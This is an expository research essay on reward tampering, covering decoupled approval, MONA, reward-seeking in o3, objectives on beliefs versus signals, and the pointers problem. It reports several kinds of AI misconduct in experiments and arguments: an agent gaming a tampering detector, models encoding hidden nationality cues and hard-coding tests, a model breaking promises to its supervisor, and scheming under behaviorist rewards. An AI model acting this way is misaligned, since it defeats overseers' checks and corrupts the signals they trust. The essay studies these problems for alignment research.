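Suppose the supervisor scores guarding the diamond at 0.9 and taping the lens at 0.5, and that taping also adds 10 to whatever score the agent receives at that step. An agent that gets feedback on the action it has just taken receives 0.9 for guarding and 10.5 for taping, so it learns to tape. Now suppose a decoupled agent tapes the lens with probability p. Its average score is 0.9 + 10p for queries about guarding and 0.5 + 10p for queries about taping. Guarding scores 0.4 higher for any p, because taping raises both averages equally.

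The proof for policy gradients, a family of methods that directly adjust the probabilities of actions, works the same way. Let δ(s, k) be the supervisor's approval of the queried action k in state s, c the amount that tampering adds, and ∇log π(k|s) the direction in which to change the policy to make k more likely. The average update is

E[(δ(s, k) + c) ∇log π(k|s)] = E[δ(s, k) ∇log π(k|s)] + E[c] · E[∇log π(k|s)]

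The agent chooses the query independently of the action that causes the corruption, so the average of the second part splits into two factors. The last factor is zero because the probabilities of all actions must add up to 1, so making some more likely makes others less likely. The average update is therefore the same as it would be without tampering.

This result assumes that tampering adds the same amount to the score for every query. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that many realistic kinds of corruption violate this assumption, and that no method can learn from feedback that a system may corrupt arbitrarily. For example, if tampering replaces every score with the same number, the scores carry no information. In the illustration, suppose taping adds 10 only to the scores for queries about taping. Those scores then average 0.5 + 10p, while scores for queries about guarding still average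 0.9, so training pushes the agent towards taping once it tapes more than 4% of the time.

The proof also requires a supervisor who knows the environment well enough to approve the right actions in advance. In the vault, people can't follow the actions well enough to do this. Decoupling protects their judgment from later interference but doesn't correct its errors.

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world. An agent collected apples, and the feedback it received depended on the distance between two blocks, which it could push or throw. They counted an episode as tampering if the feedback the agent received ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10. A network trained on the true rewards took the place of the human supervisor.

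| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action the agent took | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Secure true reward | 6% | 14.8 |

The two approval rows show results for policy gradients. With another learning method, Q-learning, decoupling reduced tampering from 26% to 12%. The figures are averages of two training runs, and the rate for ordinary reinforcement learning varied by about 20 percentage points between runs. Even the agent with a secure reward, which had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, exceeded the threshold in 6% of episodes, so the decoupled policy-gradient agent did as well as could be expected.

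The detector is an example of step 4. It caught every episode of tampering by an agent that hadn't trained against it. An agent that trained against it learned to move the two blocks alternately, a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

### Optimising one step at a time

Most of the drop in tampering came from switching to approval, before decoupling was added. The approval agents optimise only the supervisor's judgment of the next action, not a long sequence of future rewards. Uesato and colleagues observed that approval agents without decoupling moved blocks they came across while collecting apples, but didn't go out of their way to create chances to tamper.

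Farquhar and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, develop this idea into a method for systems whose plans people can't fully understand. Because an ordinary agent also optimises for future rewards, it can learn a first step whose only purpose is to make a later reward easy to get. The method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval or MONA, removes the future rewards from the objective. The agent maximises

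r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

where r_I is the immediate reward for action a in state s, and r_A is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The agent can still act with the long term in view, but only as far as the overseer can see the point of its actions. Using the same kind of causal diagrams as Everitt and colleagues, Farquhar and colleagues prove that such an agent has no incentive from its objective to control later states and rewards. It still has an incentive to influence the approval it is about to receive.

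Their simplest experiment uses a grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent is supposed to push one box into the hole. It earns 1 point for each box in the hole and loses 0.01 points per step, and the episode ends when the camera detects a box in the hole. If the agent first blocks the camera with a box, the episode continues and it can score with both boxes. Agents that optimise over several steps learn to do this, but an agent that optimises one step at a time doesn't, because blocking the camera earns nothing immediately.

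The other two experiments train language models based on Gemini 1.5 Flash on tasks with two steps:

- In the programming task, the model writes tests for a problem and then writes code to pass them. The reward for the tests covers whether they are valid and correct, but not whether they cover the whole problem. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model wrote correct tests that were trivial to pass, followed by code that got a high reward but did poorly on held-out tests. With MONA it got a lower reward but did better on the held-out tests.
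- In the loan task, the model rewrites an application without the applicant's nationality and then decides from the rewritten text alone. The experimenters made the right answer match nationality every time and cash flow only 70% of the time. The ordinary model learned to describe the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, so that its later decision could depend on nationality without the text ever mentioning it. The MONA model scored about as well as is possible without using nationality.

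The overseer in these experiments didn't have to detect the cheating, and the two methods used the same rewards. But the experimenters designed the settings to make cheating over several steps attractive, and they first told the programming model that it was a bad programmer so that training could improve its performance.

MONA doesn't prevent cheating that takes only one step. A model that flatters a user in a single answer wins approval immediately, and a coding model can write code that just returns the expected test results. Designers therefore need to divide tasks into steps small enough to judge accurately, which may be difficult with a very capable system. When one action can tape over the vault's lens, MONA helps only if the overseer can tell what the action will do.

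The approval must also not depend on what happens after the action. Farquhar and colleagues tried a version of the loan task in which a fixed copy of the model made the decision from the rewritten application, and the score of that decision was the approval. The model again learned to convey nationality through its tone. An overseer who waits to see how an action turns out may be better informed, but she also rewards whatever made the outcome look good.

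MONA limits capability because an agent can't learn a good plan that its overseer doesn't recognise as good. It would have had difficulty producing AlphaGo's 37th move, for example. In the grid experiment, inaccurate approval made the one-step agent worse at the task. Letting it optimise over a few more steps helped, but with too many steps it learned to block the camera. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, where they think better monitoring is enough.

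Christiano and colleagues had considered avoiding systems that choose plans people can't understand, but worried that such systems might be so effective that someone would build them anyway. MONA makes an objective on signals safer by limiting the optimisation, so it depends on developers accepting the limit. It doesn't show that such an objective stays reliable under strong optimisation.

### Does training on reward produce a system that seeks it?

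The argument so far assumes that a system trained on a signal will pursue it. Turner argued in 2022 that trained agents do not generally optimise for reward. He was writing mainly about policy-gradient training, in which a reward strengthens the computations that led to it. Suppose a trainer presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. While the robot works, its network is probably processing the rubbish and the bin, so training strengthens its responses to those things. If the robot later works out what the button does, it has no obvious reason to seize the button, because pressing it would only train the robot to press it more.

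Turner also rejects the argument that training must produce reward-seekers because it selects agents that get high reward. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects for reaching red objects as much as for getting reward. Similarly, evolution selected for genetic fitness, but people don't pursue it as their main aim.

Yudkowsky accepts part of this. An earlier point in his list is that training on an exact loss function doesn't make a system pursue that function in new situations. He and Turner both think that a trained system's goal can differ from its reward. Yudkowsky concludes that developers can't control what the goal will be, while Turner suggests that developers stop looking for an objective that is safe to maximise and work out how training shapes a system's motives.

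Turner's objection doesn't apply to every system. He accepts that AIXI would seize its reward, because it is designed to maximise reward. The planner in the vault likewise searches for the plan with the highest score, so it doesn't need to have learned a desire for a high score. Turner suggests the key factor may be how much of a system's computation goes into searching for plans while it runs.

Under this objection, whether step 4 holds for a system trained by trial and error depends on what happens during training. Rewards can only strengthen behaviour that occurs, so an agent that never tries tampering won't learn it this way. In the experiments by Metoyer and by Uesato and colleagues, an exploring agent could easily come across tampering.

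In 2025 Turner revised part of his view. He had assumed that an agent would acquire other goals before it learned about reward, but a language model has already read about rewards before reinforcement learning begins. Training could therefore strengthen thoughts about getting a reward from the start, and he now thinks it more likely that a system will optimise for reward. He distinguishes optimising for reward from finding unintended solutions, such as hard-coding the answers to tests, and thinks such solutions account for nearly all the cheating seen so far. He takes the low rate of reward tampering in Denison and colleagues' experiment as support for his original prediction.

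A model's motive is hard to infer from behaviour alone because, like the honest reporter and the human simulator, a model whose goal is to do what its developers intend and one whose goal is a high score can act the same throughout training. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tried to tell these motives apart by changing what a model believes about its grader, the process that scores its outputs. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on these beliefs.

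The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents. One copy's documents described a grader that preferred one way of writing code and company leaders who preferred the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The researchers measured reward-seeking by how much the two copies' code differed in the direction their graders preferred. The documents set the grader against the leaders because a model that learned only the grader's preference might assume that users shared it.

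They applied the method to four stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 model that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the model increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. Its preferences among other authorities, such as users and company leaders, changed little.

In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and could then finish its task only by breaking the promise. An early version of the model broke the promise 40% of the time when the documents had described a grader that rewarded finishing the task, and 24% when they had described one that rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%. A test about falsifying regulatory reports gave a similar pattern.

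Training a model to cheat on tests also increased reward-seeking. On one choice of coding style, the average shift in the grader's favour was 33 percentage points for OpenAI's original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for a version that had learned to cheat. For another model, Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 to 15 points.

Højmark and colleagues point out that the evidence for an increase during training comes from a single run, and that most of the tests were short programming tasks. They also had to revise the documents many times to get reliable results, so a low score on a new model could mean that the documents hadn't worked.

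These results don't establish the kind of reward optimisation Turner doubted. He asks for a system that reliably chooses reward over completing the task when it can't have both, and that tries to influence the reward signal itself. The late o3 version completed its task when it broke its promise, and it didn't tamper with the grader. Højmark and colleagues also count a model as reward-seeking if it pleases the grader for some other purpose, such as avoiding changes to its goals.

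But step 4 requires only that the system do what it believes the grader will reward when this conflicts with what the developers want. It need not value reward for its own sake. The late o3 version did this often, and the tendency grew with training. Turner's objection shows that reward-seeking doesn't follow from the definition of reinforcement learning, but it gives less assurance about the models developers train.

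### When the conclusion holds

More capable systems are also better at doing the task honestly. In the vault, taping the lens scores 0.99 and guarding scores 0.90, so taping wins. If the system could guard the diamond with probability 0.995, guarding would win again. So stronger optimisation leads to tampering only if it raises the score from tampering more than the score from honest work.

This is likely when the signal has no upper limit. In the experiments by Uesato and colleagues, the ordinary agent's rewards were roughly 300 times the normal scale, because moving the blocks could produce numbers that collecting apples could not. An upper limit reduces the advantage of tampering, but honest and faked results may then both score near the limit, so the system's choice between them may depend on small differences in reliability or effort.

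Step 5 therefore holds for a given signal and system under the following conditions:

- The signal doesn't settle what the designers care about. This is true of a camera pointed at a diamond but not of the result of a chess game, as long as the mechanism that reports it is intact.
- The system can bring about an unacceptable state that gives a good signal. Sealed and independent sensors make this harder, but the designers have to keep ahead of the system's abilities.
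- The unacceptable state scores higher than any acceptable one the system can reach. Decoupled feedback can prevent this if the supervisor judges actions correctly in advance and tampering affects all her scores equally.
- The optimisation covers the plans that lead to the unacceptable state. Training may never try them, and MONA removes the reward for setting them up over several steps, at some cost in performance.
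- The system acts on the signal, either because it searches for the plan with the highest score or because training has made it do what it expects the grader to reward. If it doesn't, a system trained only on signals might still pursue the outcome its designers wanted, although they couldn't confirm this from the signals alone.

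## Whether an objective must refer to unobserved states

When those conditions hold, designers can't rely on an objective that depends only on the signal. But the objective need not concern the latent state, such as whether the diamond is really in the vault. It can instead depend on the whole history of observations and actions, or on the beliefs an agent forms from that history, since an agent has both without seeing the state.

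### Why no score for the camera reading works

Any objective on the camera's reading has the same problem as the suspicious rater's marks. If a visible diamond scores higher than a missing one, taping scores best. If a visible diamond scores lower, doing nothing scores best. If the two score the same, the system is indifferent between taping and doing nothing.

A similar argument covers richer readings, such as video. Suppose the system tapes the lens in about 82% of cases and does nothing in the rest, so that the camera shows a diamond exactly 90% of the time, as it does when the system guards the diamond. Any objective on the reading gives this mixture the same average score as guarding. The mixture's score is an average of the scores for taping and doing nothing, so at least one of those scores at least as high as guarding. The same reasoning applies whenever a mixture of unwanted actions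 can reproduce the readings that good work produces. It doesn't apply if guarding keeps a diamond on the screen more reliably than any trick.

### Letting the objective depend on actions

The system also has a record of its own actions, so a designer could reward a visible diamond only if the system hasn't taped a photograph over the lens. Guarding and idling would still score 0.9 and 0.5, but taping would score 0.

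Another option is to reward the probability that the diamond is safe, given both the action and the reading. When the lens is clear, the reading shows whether the diamond is safe, so this probability is 1 or 0. When a photograph covers the lens, the reading gives no information about the diamond, so the probability is 0.5 for any reading.

| Action | Visible diamond, if no photo taped | Belief that the diamond is safe | Diamond itself |
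|---|---|---|---|
| Guard | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Do nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Tape the photo over the lens | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Guarding scores highest under both new objectives, and the system can compute both from the history. The rater's marks failed because she had to judge the footage without knowing which action had produced it.

The last two columns agree for a general reason. Let U(s) be any utility function on states, and suppose that the system's model of the world is fixed. For each history h, define

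u(h) = E[U(s) | h] = Σ P(s|h) U(s)

For a utility function U over states, u(h) is the average utility of the states the system might be in, given the history h of everything it has done and observed. Averaging u(h) over the histories a policy can produce gives the average of U(s) under that policy, because grouping the cases by history first doesn't change the average. Every policy therefore gets the same expected score from u as from U, so the same policy is best for both.

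Hibbard (2011) uses essentially this formula in *Model-based Utility Functions*. He remarks that an agent's utility would ideally come from the actual state of its environment, but that this is impossible, so he computes it from the model the agent has inferred. In this sense, any objective that a running system can compute is a function of its history, even if people describe it as an objective on the state.

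The equivalence also extends to remedies that treat the intended reward function as a latent variable. Armstrong (2020), in *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms*, sketched a translation between a formalism with rewards on histories and the one that Everitt and colleagues use, in which data give the agent evidence about the reward its user intended. He argues that, from the agent's side, the intended reward function is essentially part of the environment, and that the agent's rule for estimating rewards from data determines its behaviour.

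### Rewards that already contain the answer

Claim 7 of Everitt and colleagues generalises the rule against photographs. A deterministic policy always takes the same action after the same history. Since the history records every action, a reward function can depend on whether the agent has followed a particular deterministic policy so far. If some such policy reliably does the task, a reward function can reward the agent only while it follows that policy, so tampering gets no reward. In the grid world where the agent can tape fake diamonds to its lens, this function would reward it for stepping up, stepping right and then stopping. In the vault, the function would give a reward of 1 for guarding and 0 for anything else, without using the camera.

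Everitt and colleagues call this remedy conceptually simple but perhaps impractical, because anyone who knew the right policy could usually just program it. They would prefer to combine a reward function that recognises whether the task is complete with an agent that searches for efficient ways to complete it. The existence of a history-based reward also shows little by itself. Kosoy (2019) points out in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* that it is easy to construct one that makes any given policy optimal, which would include a policy of smashing the diamond.

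The rule against photographs has a milder version of the same weakness, because it covers only the trick its author thought of. Suppose the system puts a glass copy on the pedestal. The camera then shows a diamond with probability 0.99, but the real diamond stays with probability 0.5. The lens is clear, so this plan scores 0.99 under the rule, higher than guarding. It scores 0.5 under the objective on the belief, as long as the system's model represents the copy. The rule can also be too strict. A system that guards the diamond while a photograph covers the lens scores 0 under the rule, although the diamond is safe with probability 0.9.

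Applying the rule also requires some inference about the state. A history records commands to motors, not their results, such as a photograph taped over the lens. Whether a series of commands covers the lens depends on where the robot arm was and what it was holding.

Hibbard argues that designers who know the environment completely, as in chess, can write the utility function directly in terms of its states. If they know nothing about the environment, they can't define a utility function on a model of it, and he sees no good way to define one on observations either. Even a utility function that equals the observed reward assumes that rewards from the environment accurately indicate what the agent should do.

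A function of the history can select the same behaviour as an objective defined on states, so the failure of signals doesn't force designers to use one. It supports the narrower claim that a function has to infer what happened in the world to correctly score actions that nobody foresaw. With a function like the one in Claim 7, the designers did this inference when they chose the policy, while with a reward on beliefs, the system does it as it runs.

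A planner that chooses to replace a diamond with a glass copy because its model predicts convincing footage probably also has the information it needs to discount that footage. An agent that learns by trial and error could find the same trick without understanding why it works, and might then wrongly believe the diamond was safe.

### Judging plans by a fixed function

In 2011, Daniel Dewey proposed agents with utility functions over histories and called them observation-utility maximizers. Like agents that score every future step with their present reward function, they use their current function to judge any plan to change it, so the plan scores poorly. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) find it striking that an advanced reinforcement-learning agent gets around one safeguard after another, yet the problem vanishes when the agent is made an observation-utility maximizer.

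Sensor tampering is still possible, as it is for those other agents, so Dewey's design solves the vault problem only if the utility function uses the history to account for the photograph. But Dewey doesn't require designers to write one finished function. According to Hibbard, the agent can hold a pool of possible utility functions and learn from its observations how much weight to give each.

### Rewarding an agent's beliefs

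Hibbard proposes computing utility from the agent's learned model. He compares this to his concern for his dogs, who are out of sight but who he believes are resting in the kitchen and judges to be reasonably happy. He would avoid delusions that stopped him from knowing how they were. A film on television also deceives his senses, but it changes only his idea of the story, not of the real world.

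He tests the idea on two small examples. In the first, the environment contains three hidden yes-or-no variables that normally follow a fixed cycle. At each step there is a 1% chance that one of them takes the wrong value. The agent observes two of the variables and scores 1 whenever it correctly names the third. It can also overwrite its observations with any values, which serves as a simple delusion box.

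The agent's expected score is the probability that its guess is right. If it overwrites its observations, it has to guess from old information, which lowers its expected score. After 50 steps, there is only about a 60% chance that the cycle has run without a slip. Hibbard proves that this agent will not use the box (Proposition 3). In the second example, the agent has to predict a value that can change only every fourth step. It is right 87.5% of the time if it keeps watching and 50% if it doesn't.

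These results don't contradict Ring and Orseau's finding that several kinds of agent would use a delusion box. As Hibbard explains, their agents valued only observations, whereas his utility function also depends on actions. If it didn't, the agent couldn't take account of having blinded itself. In a later book, *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), he adds that such a utility function must depend on the entire history, because the agent infers its model from all of it.

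Hibbard presents this as a demonstration by example, not as a proof about a broad class of agents. He also notes an exception in deterministic environments, where an agent that has learned an accurate model can predict everything without looking, so it places no extra value on further observation. Similarly, in the vault example, an objective on the belief gives 0.9 to guarding whether the lens is clear or covered. An agent with this objective has a reason to keep the camera working only if it needs the footage for a later decision.

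Designers can create such a reason by using a reward function that, as Everitt and colleagues suggest, gives reward only when it is clear that the agent has completed the task. Suppose the vault system earns 1 if the probability that the diamond is safe exceeds 0.95, and 0 otherwise. Guarding with a clear lens scores 0.9 and idling scores 0.5. Taping the lens, using the glass copy and guarding behind a photograph all score 0, because none of them raises the probability above 0.95. The reward function doesn't refer to photographs or copies, but it needs a model that represents their effects.

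### When the model changes

The equivalence between utilities on states and on histories assumed a fixed model. Suppose the system's first model assigns zero probability to glass copies, and the designers use it to compute u(h) and store the result. The stored function will score every apparent diamond seen through a clear lens at 1, even after the system learns that copies exist. A system with an objective on the state would use its new model to revise the score. Designers could avoid this difference by starting with a range of models that includes every model the system might later adopt, but they would have to foresee them all.

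Everitt and colleagues study a related problem with rewards on beliefs, which is that two models can represent the same belief differently. One model might record 90% confidence that the diamond is safe as (0.9, 0.1), and another as (0.1, 0.9). If the reward function reads the first number, it will reward the loss of the diamond once the second model replaces the first.

Their two results are about how an agent handles such a change when it plans. They correspond to the two designs for agents whose reward function changes:

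- An agent that takes future changes of model into account may have an instrumental goal to preserve its present model (Claim 8). It could also make sure that the reward function changes along with the model. Otherwise it has a reason to resist retraining, even when the new model would be more accurate.
- An agent that plans as if its present model will last has no instrumental goal to influence the model (Claim 9). It won't resist retraining, but it has no reason to keep the reward function and the model in step either, so the designers have to do that.

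Both claims assume that the reward function is fixed and that the model affects the world only through the agent's actions. Everitt and colleagues conclude that rewards on beliefs then solve input tampering only if the reward function accurately determines from the agent's beliefs whether the task is complete. Otherwise the agent may reach beliefs for which the reward is wrong. They think an accurate reward function is possible in principle, because the relation between states and beliefs stays stable if the agent doesn't tamper with its model. Everitt and Hutter note that in practice it may be hard to write a utility function for a neural network whose internal states its designers can't interpret.

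The beliefs also have to contain the relevant information. A belief state only summarises the history, so it can't contain more information than the history does, and a reward on the history can capture any task that a reward on beliefs can. Training a model to predict observations doesn't reward it for tracking the diamond unless some possible future observation would reveal where the diamond is. In the grid world, the agent can clear the fake diamonds from its lens, so a good predictor keeps track of the real ones. If nobody will ever remove the photograph from the vault's camera or look inside, a model can predict the camera images without error and without tracking the diamond.

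### Rewards that no experiment could check

Kosoy considers agents that never directly perceive their rewards. Her example is Alice, who lives in Dominica and donates to a malaria charity to save someone in Africa. She will usually not see the result. Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues also object to the standard assumption that an agent can always observe its rewards in *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2024).

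Replacing such a reward with its expected value given the history is the same step as replacing U(s) with u(h). Kosoy confirms that this preserves the expected utility of every policy, but the new reward function is more complex, which may make learning harder for a general-purpose algorithm. The replacement also changes the agent's regret, meaning how far it falls short of an agent that knew the true environment from the start.

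She illustrates this with an agent that has two actions and always receives the same observation. In one possible environment, the first action always leads to a state worth 1 and the second to a state worth 0. In the other, the values are swapped. If the agent thinks both environments are equally likely, it expects 0.5 at every step whatever it does, for an expected total of 5 when rewards are discounted by a factor of 0.9 per step. An agent that knew the environment would get 9.5, since it starts in a neutral state worth 0.5 and gets 1 at every later step. With the expected reward, even the informed agent gets only 5, so the calculation no longer shows the shortfall of 4.5.

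The problem arises when a reward depends on a difference no experiment could detect. Kosoy therefore proposes defining rewards only on states that an agent could tell apart by interacting with them. She proves that for every such reward function, some experiment gives an estimate of the reward that is correct on average. However, the experiment may reduce the reward. In her example, a machine makes paperclips inside a closed box, and opening the shutter to look ruins them. The shutter therefore has to stay closed most of the time, leaving the reward unseen.

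The diamond may be unobserved at the moment of scoring, but someone could open the vault and check. Kosoy's agent can't learn to pursue a state that has no observable consequences at all, even if its objective is defined on that state.

### Rewards that depend only on behaviour

A planner that computes its own score can apply a rule against taping a photograph over the camera lens even when nobody is watching. Designers who train a system with rewards have to apply the rule themselves, and because they can punish only the tampering they detect, in practice they penalize the system for getting caught.

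Byrnes (2025), in *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming*, uses this problem to argue for a much stronger claim. He calls a reward function behaviorist if it depends on what a system does and not on what it is thinking, and he thinks almost every reward function in the research literature is behaviorist. He argues that such rewards will eventually produce AI that schemes, meaning it acts cooperatively while secretly looking for opportunities to do things like take over the world. His main concern is future AI that works on principles similar to the human brain's, but he expects the argument to apply equally to language models if they get most of their competence from reinforcement learning.

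This is an argument about future systems, not an experimental result. As with the general argument, it is uncertain whether training actually produces the motive that best fits the rewards. Unlike in the vault argument, the missing information is about the system rather than the diamond. A reward based on a system's thoughts would also require its designers to infer those thoughts, for instance from the system's internal activations. Byrnes accepts that his pessimistic argument applies to at least some rewards of this kind too.

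### Helpers that share the goal but hide information

An objective on a latent variable can also go wrong if the system can change that variable in an unwanted way. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that correctly identifies what matters in human preferences and tries to satisfy them. If a drug could make people care only about taking it, the agent might have a reason to give it to them, because their new preferences would be easier to satisfy.

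Even a system with exactly the right objective may interfere with what people see. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) study a human and an AI assistant who share a reward function and each see only part of the world. Only the human knows the reward function, so the assistant has to learn it. They say an action interferes with observations if another action would have the same effect on the world and the immediate reward but give the human a strictly more informative observation. They find three reasons why an assistant might interfere.

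The assistant may know something that it can communicate only by hiding something else. Suppose a guard watches two screens, and the vault's system knows that one camera has frozen on an old image. If the system can't send messages but can switch screens off, blanking the frozen one warns the guard not to trust it. Emmons and colleagues prove that the best assistant must sometimes interfere with what the human sees in this way, even when the human acts optimally. This is consistent with the standard result in decision theory that extra information can't hurt a rational decision-maker. Each blanking removes information, but the guard learns more from the pattern of blanking than from two permanently lit screens. Emmons and colleagues also prove that there is always an optimal solution without interference when interference is judged over the assistant's whole policy.

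Interference can also help an assistant learn what the human wants, if she chooses only by immediate reward. For instance, an assistant trying to learn whether she prefers tea or coffee might not mention that today's coffee is cold, so that her choice reveals her usual taste. Emmons and colleagues prove that this incentive disappears if the human plays optimally or can tell the assistant her preferences directly.

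The third reason is that people make mistakes. Emmons and colleagues use a common model in which a person is less likely to pick the worse of two options when the gap between them is larger. For a gap of d, the probability of a wrong choice is 1/(1 + eᵈ). Suppose one option is always better, by 2 half the time and by 6 the other half. If the person knows the gap, they choose wrongly about 6% of the time. If the assistant hides the gap and they assume the average of 4, they choose wrongly about 2% of the time.

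Emmons and colleagues avoid calling this deception. A human who knows the assistant's policy, or at least has a well-founded idea of it, can still form beliefs with accurate probabilities, although she will be less certain. A person who takes every reading at face value doesn't have this protection against false beliefs. In their experimental model, interference let the assistant pass on what it knew but destroyed other useful information, and its incentive to interfere grew with the amount of private information it had.

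## Whose variables the objective refers to

Designers who reward the diamond's presence instead of the camera image still need a model in which that presence is a variable. In the vault example this was easy, because the designers had written the model themselves. A system that learns its own model may have no variable for the diamond, or may spread that information over thousands of unnamed variables. Friedl and colleagues left this complication out of their impossibility theorems by assuming that the AI and its developers use the same variables.

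### Values as a function of a person's own model

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, makes the complication his subject in *The Pointers Problem* (2020). He represents a person as an idealised Bayesian agent. Her world model is a network of variables, written X, joined by arrows that run from causes to effects. She chooses the action x that maximises

E[u(X) | do(X_A = x)]

u is her utility function and X_A is the variable for her action. "do" means that she sets this variable by acting, rather than learning its value. E is the average over everything that might follow, weighted by the probabilities in her model.

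Hardly any of the variables in a person's utility function are observations. She infers trees, cars and other people from the light that reaches her eyes, and her utility depends on the trees, cars and people. Her utility is therefore a function of latent variables in her model of the world.

She also wants the true values of those variables to count, not her estimates of them. She wants other people to be happy, not just to look happy to her. She may hope that someone who went missing ten years ago is living a good life, and never find out whether they are. In a later review of his post, Wentworth imagines paying someone to etch our names on a plaque and launch it out of the solar system. If the engraver leaves the names off, we will probably never know, but we won't have got what we wanted.

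An AI that tries to learn such values from ratings can go wrong without intending to mislead. Suppose it shows a person pictures from several possible worlds and asks her to rank them. In one world, a genocide is quietly taking place in an obscure country. The AI doesn't yet know that this matters to her, so it doesn't point it out, and she probably misses it. She gives low ranks only to the worlds whose pictures happen to include news reports of mass graves, so the AI concludes that she mainly wants to keep mass graves out of the news.

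The AI could instead describe its possible actions and ask her to rank them. As in decoupled approval, this works only if she can predict their effects. Wentworth adds that some actions might not fit into her model, just as genetic engineering would not have fit into a premodern thinker's model.

Watching what she does is no better. She may value the happiness of people she will never meet or affect, and none of her choices will show it. If her utility is a sum of terms, one for each person, and a decision affects only the third person, she can choose well by comparing the third term across her options, without thinking about anyone else. Her choices also can't show that she cares about true values rather than her own estimates of them. An agent that maximises the expected utility of the state makes the same choices as one that maximises its own best estimate of that utility, for the same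 reason that u(h) could replace U(s) in the last section.

Wentworth's hardest example is a person who values the happiness of ghosts. She wants ghosts to be happy, not just to believe that they are. But if ghosts don't exist, there is nothing in the world that an AI could improve for her. He concludes that talk of values "actually being satisfied" is a type error, a programmer's term for giving a function the wrong kind of input, because her utility function takes objects in her model as inputs, and the world may not contain them.

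The pointers problem is to work out which functions of which variables, in the environment or in another agent's model, correspond to the latent variables in a given agent's model, and what "correspond" means. To that agent, her latent variables seem to point to real things she can learn about, which is where the name comes from.

### A helper with a better model

An AI meant to help this person could plan with her model or its own. Her model may predict badly, so a plan that looks excellent in it may fail. The AI's model may predict well but lack the variables her utility depends on. Better engineering doesn't solve this problem, because designers can improve the AI's model but can't choose hers.

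Sometimes the variables of the two models are easy to match. In the vault that Christiano and colleagues describe, the direct translator can find the diamond by checking the predictor's variable for each point in space, because the two models have the same concept of a diamond and differ only in detail. This works even for places the person has never thought about, since a very distant diamond is still "out of the country".

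Translation gets harder if the predictor tracks only subatomic particles, a case a reader raised under ARC's contest announcement. The translator has to work out which of billions of particles make up the diamond. As in the Game of Life example, a correct translation still exists, but it may be more complex than the human simulator. For the contest, ARC assumed that some translation always exists, however long it is and however much computation it takes.

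This assumption may fail. Demski (2021) uses the example of depression in *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*. People talk about depression as a single hidden condition, but many psychologists believe it is a set of phenomena that reinforce one another. Suppose people couldn't grasp the detailed picture, and an AI modelled every link between the phenomena but had no variable for depression. People would ask the AI to reduce something its model doesn't contain. It could take a weighted average of the symptoms, but different weights would favour different treatments, and its model would give no reason to prefer one.

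Demski describes two bad solutions. The AI could try to convince people that depression has been cured, which again makes their beliefs the target. Or it could adopt their flawed model and treat them less effectively than it otherwise would.

### An agent that replaces its own model

A single agent can run into the same difficulty when it learns. De Blanc (2011) calls this an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, where an ontology is the model an agent uses to describe its environment. His example is an agent that knows classical physics and has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which its designers specified by the movement of atoms. If the agent then switches to quantum physics, its new model may not contain atoms as clearly defined objects, in which case its goal no longer has a definite meaning.

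The agent could avoid the crisis if its utility depended only on its observations, as AIXI's does, because those observations stay the same when its model changes. De Blanc rejects this option because designers care about changes in the environment, and the agent may try to manipulate any signal used to represent those changes.

De Blanc proposes to translate the goal instead. Let U be the utility function on the states of the old model, and let φ map each state of the new model to a probability distribution over old states. The composition U∘φ then assigns a utility to every new state. To find φ, he looks for the pair of maps, one in each direction, that makes the models match each other most closely. If the agent translates a state into the other model, predicts the result of an action there and translates back, the answer should be close to what it would have predicted directly. The two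 models should also predict similar observations. He measures the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

De Blanc tested this on an agent in a corridor. The agent can move left or right and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It wants to stand at the right end and believes the corridor has four cells, but then learns that it has five. De Blanc's program found several candidate maps, and the best of ten runs gave the translation below. The last column applies the same map to a goal he doesn't consider, standing in the third of the original four cells.

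| New cell | Corresponding old cell | Utility if the goal was the right end | Utility if the goal was the third cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The original goal survives, because the agent still wants to stand at the right end. The goal of standing in the third cell is less straightforward, because that cell was both one step from the right end and two steps from the left in the old corridor, and these are different cells in the new one. The map ranks the cell next to the right end higher. Someone who had wanted the agent two steps from the left would disagree, but her reasons can't affect the map, which depends only on the structure of the two models.

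De Blanc calls his method ad hoc. It works only for models with finitely many states and fixed sensors and actions, and it takes too much computation for large models. He suggests that a programmer could write a utility function for one model she understands and translate it to all the others before turning the agent on.

Kosoy proposes a stricter version of this in her review of Wentworth's post. Her agent starts with a fixed model that contains the things it cares about but only partly specifies the laws governing them. It considers only hypotheses that refine this model, each with its own map back to the original states. The reward then has a meaning under every hypothesis the agent can adopt, so no crisis arises. But the agent has to fit whatever it learns to the original model, and Kosoy relies on that model being loose enough to accommodate many possible worlds.

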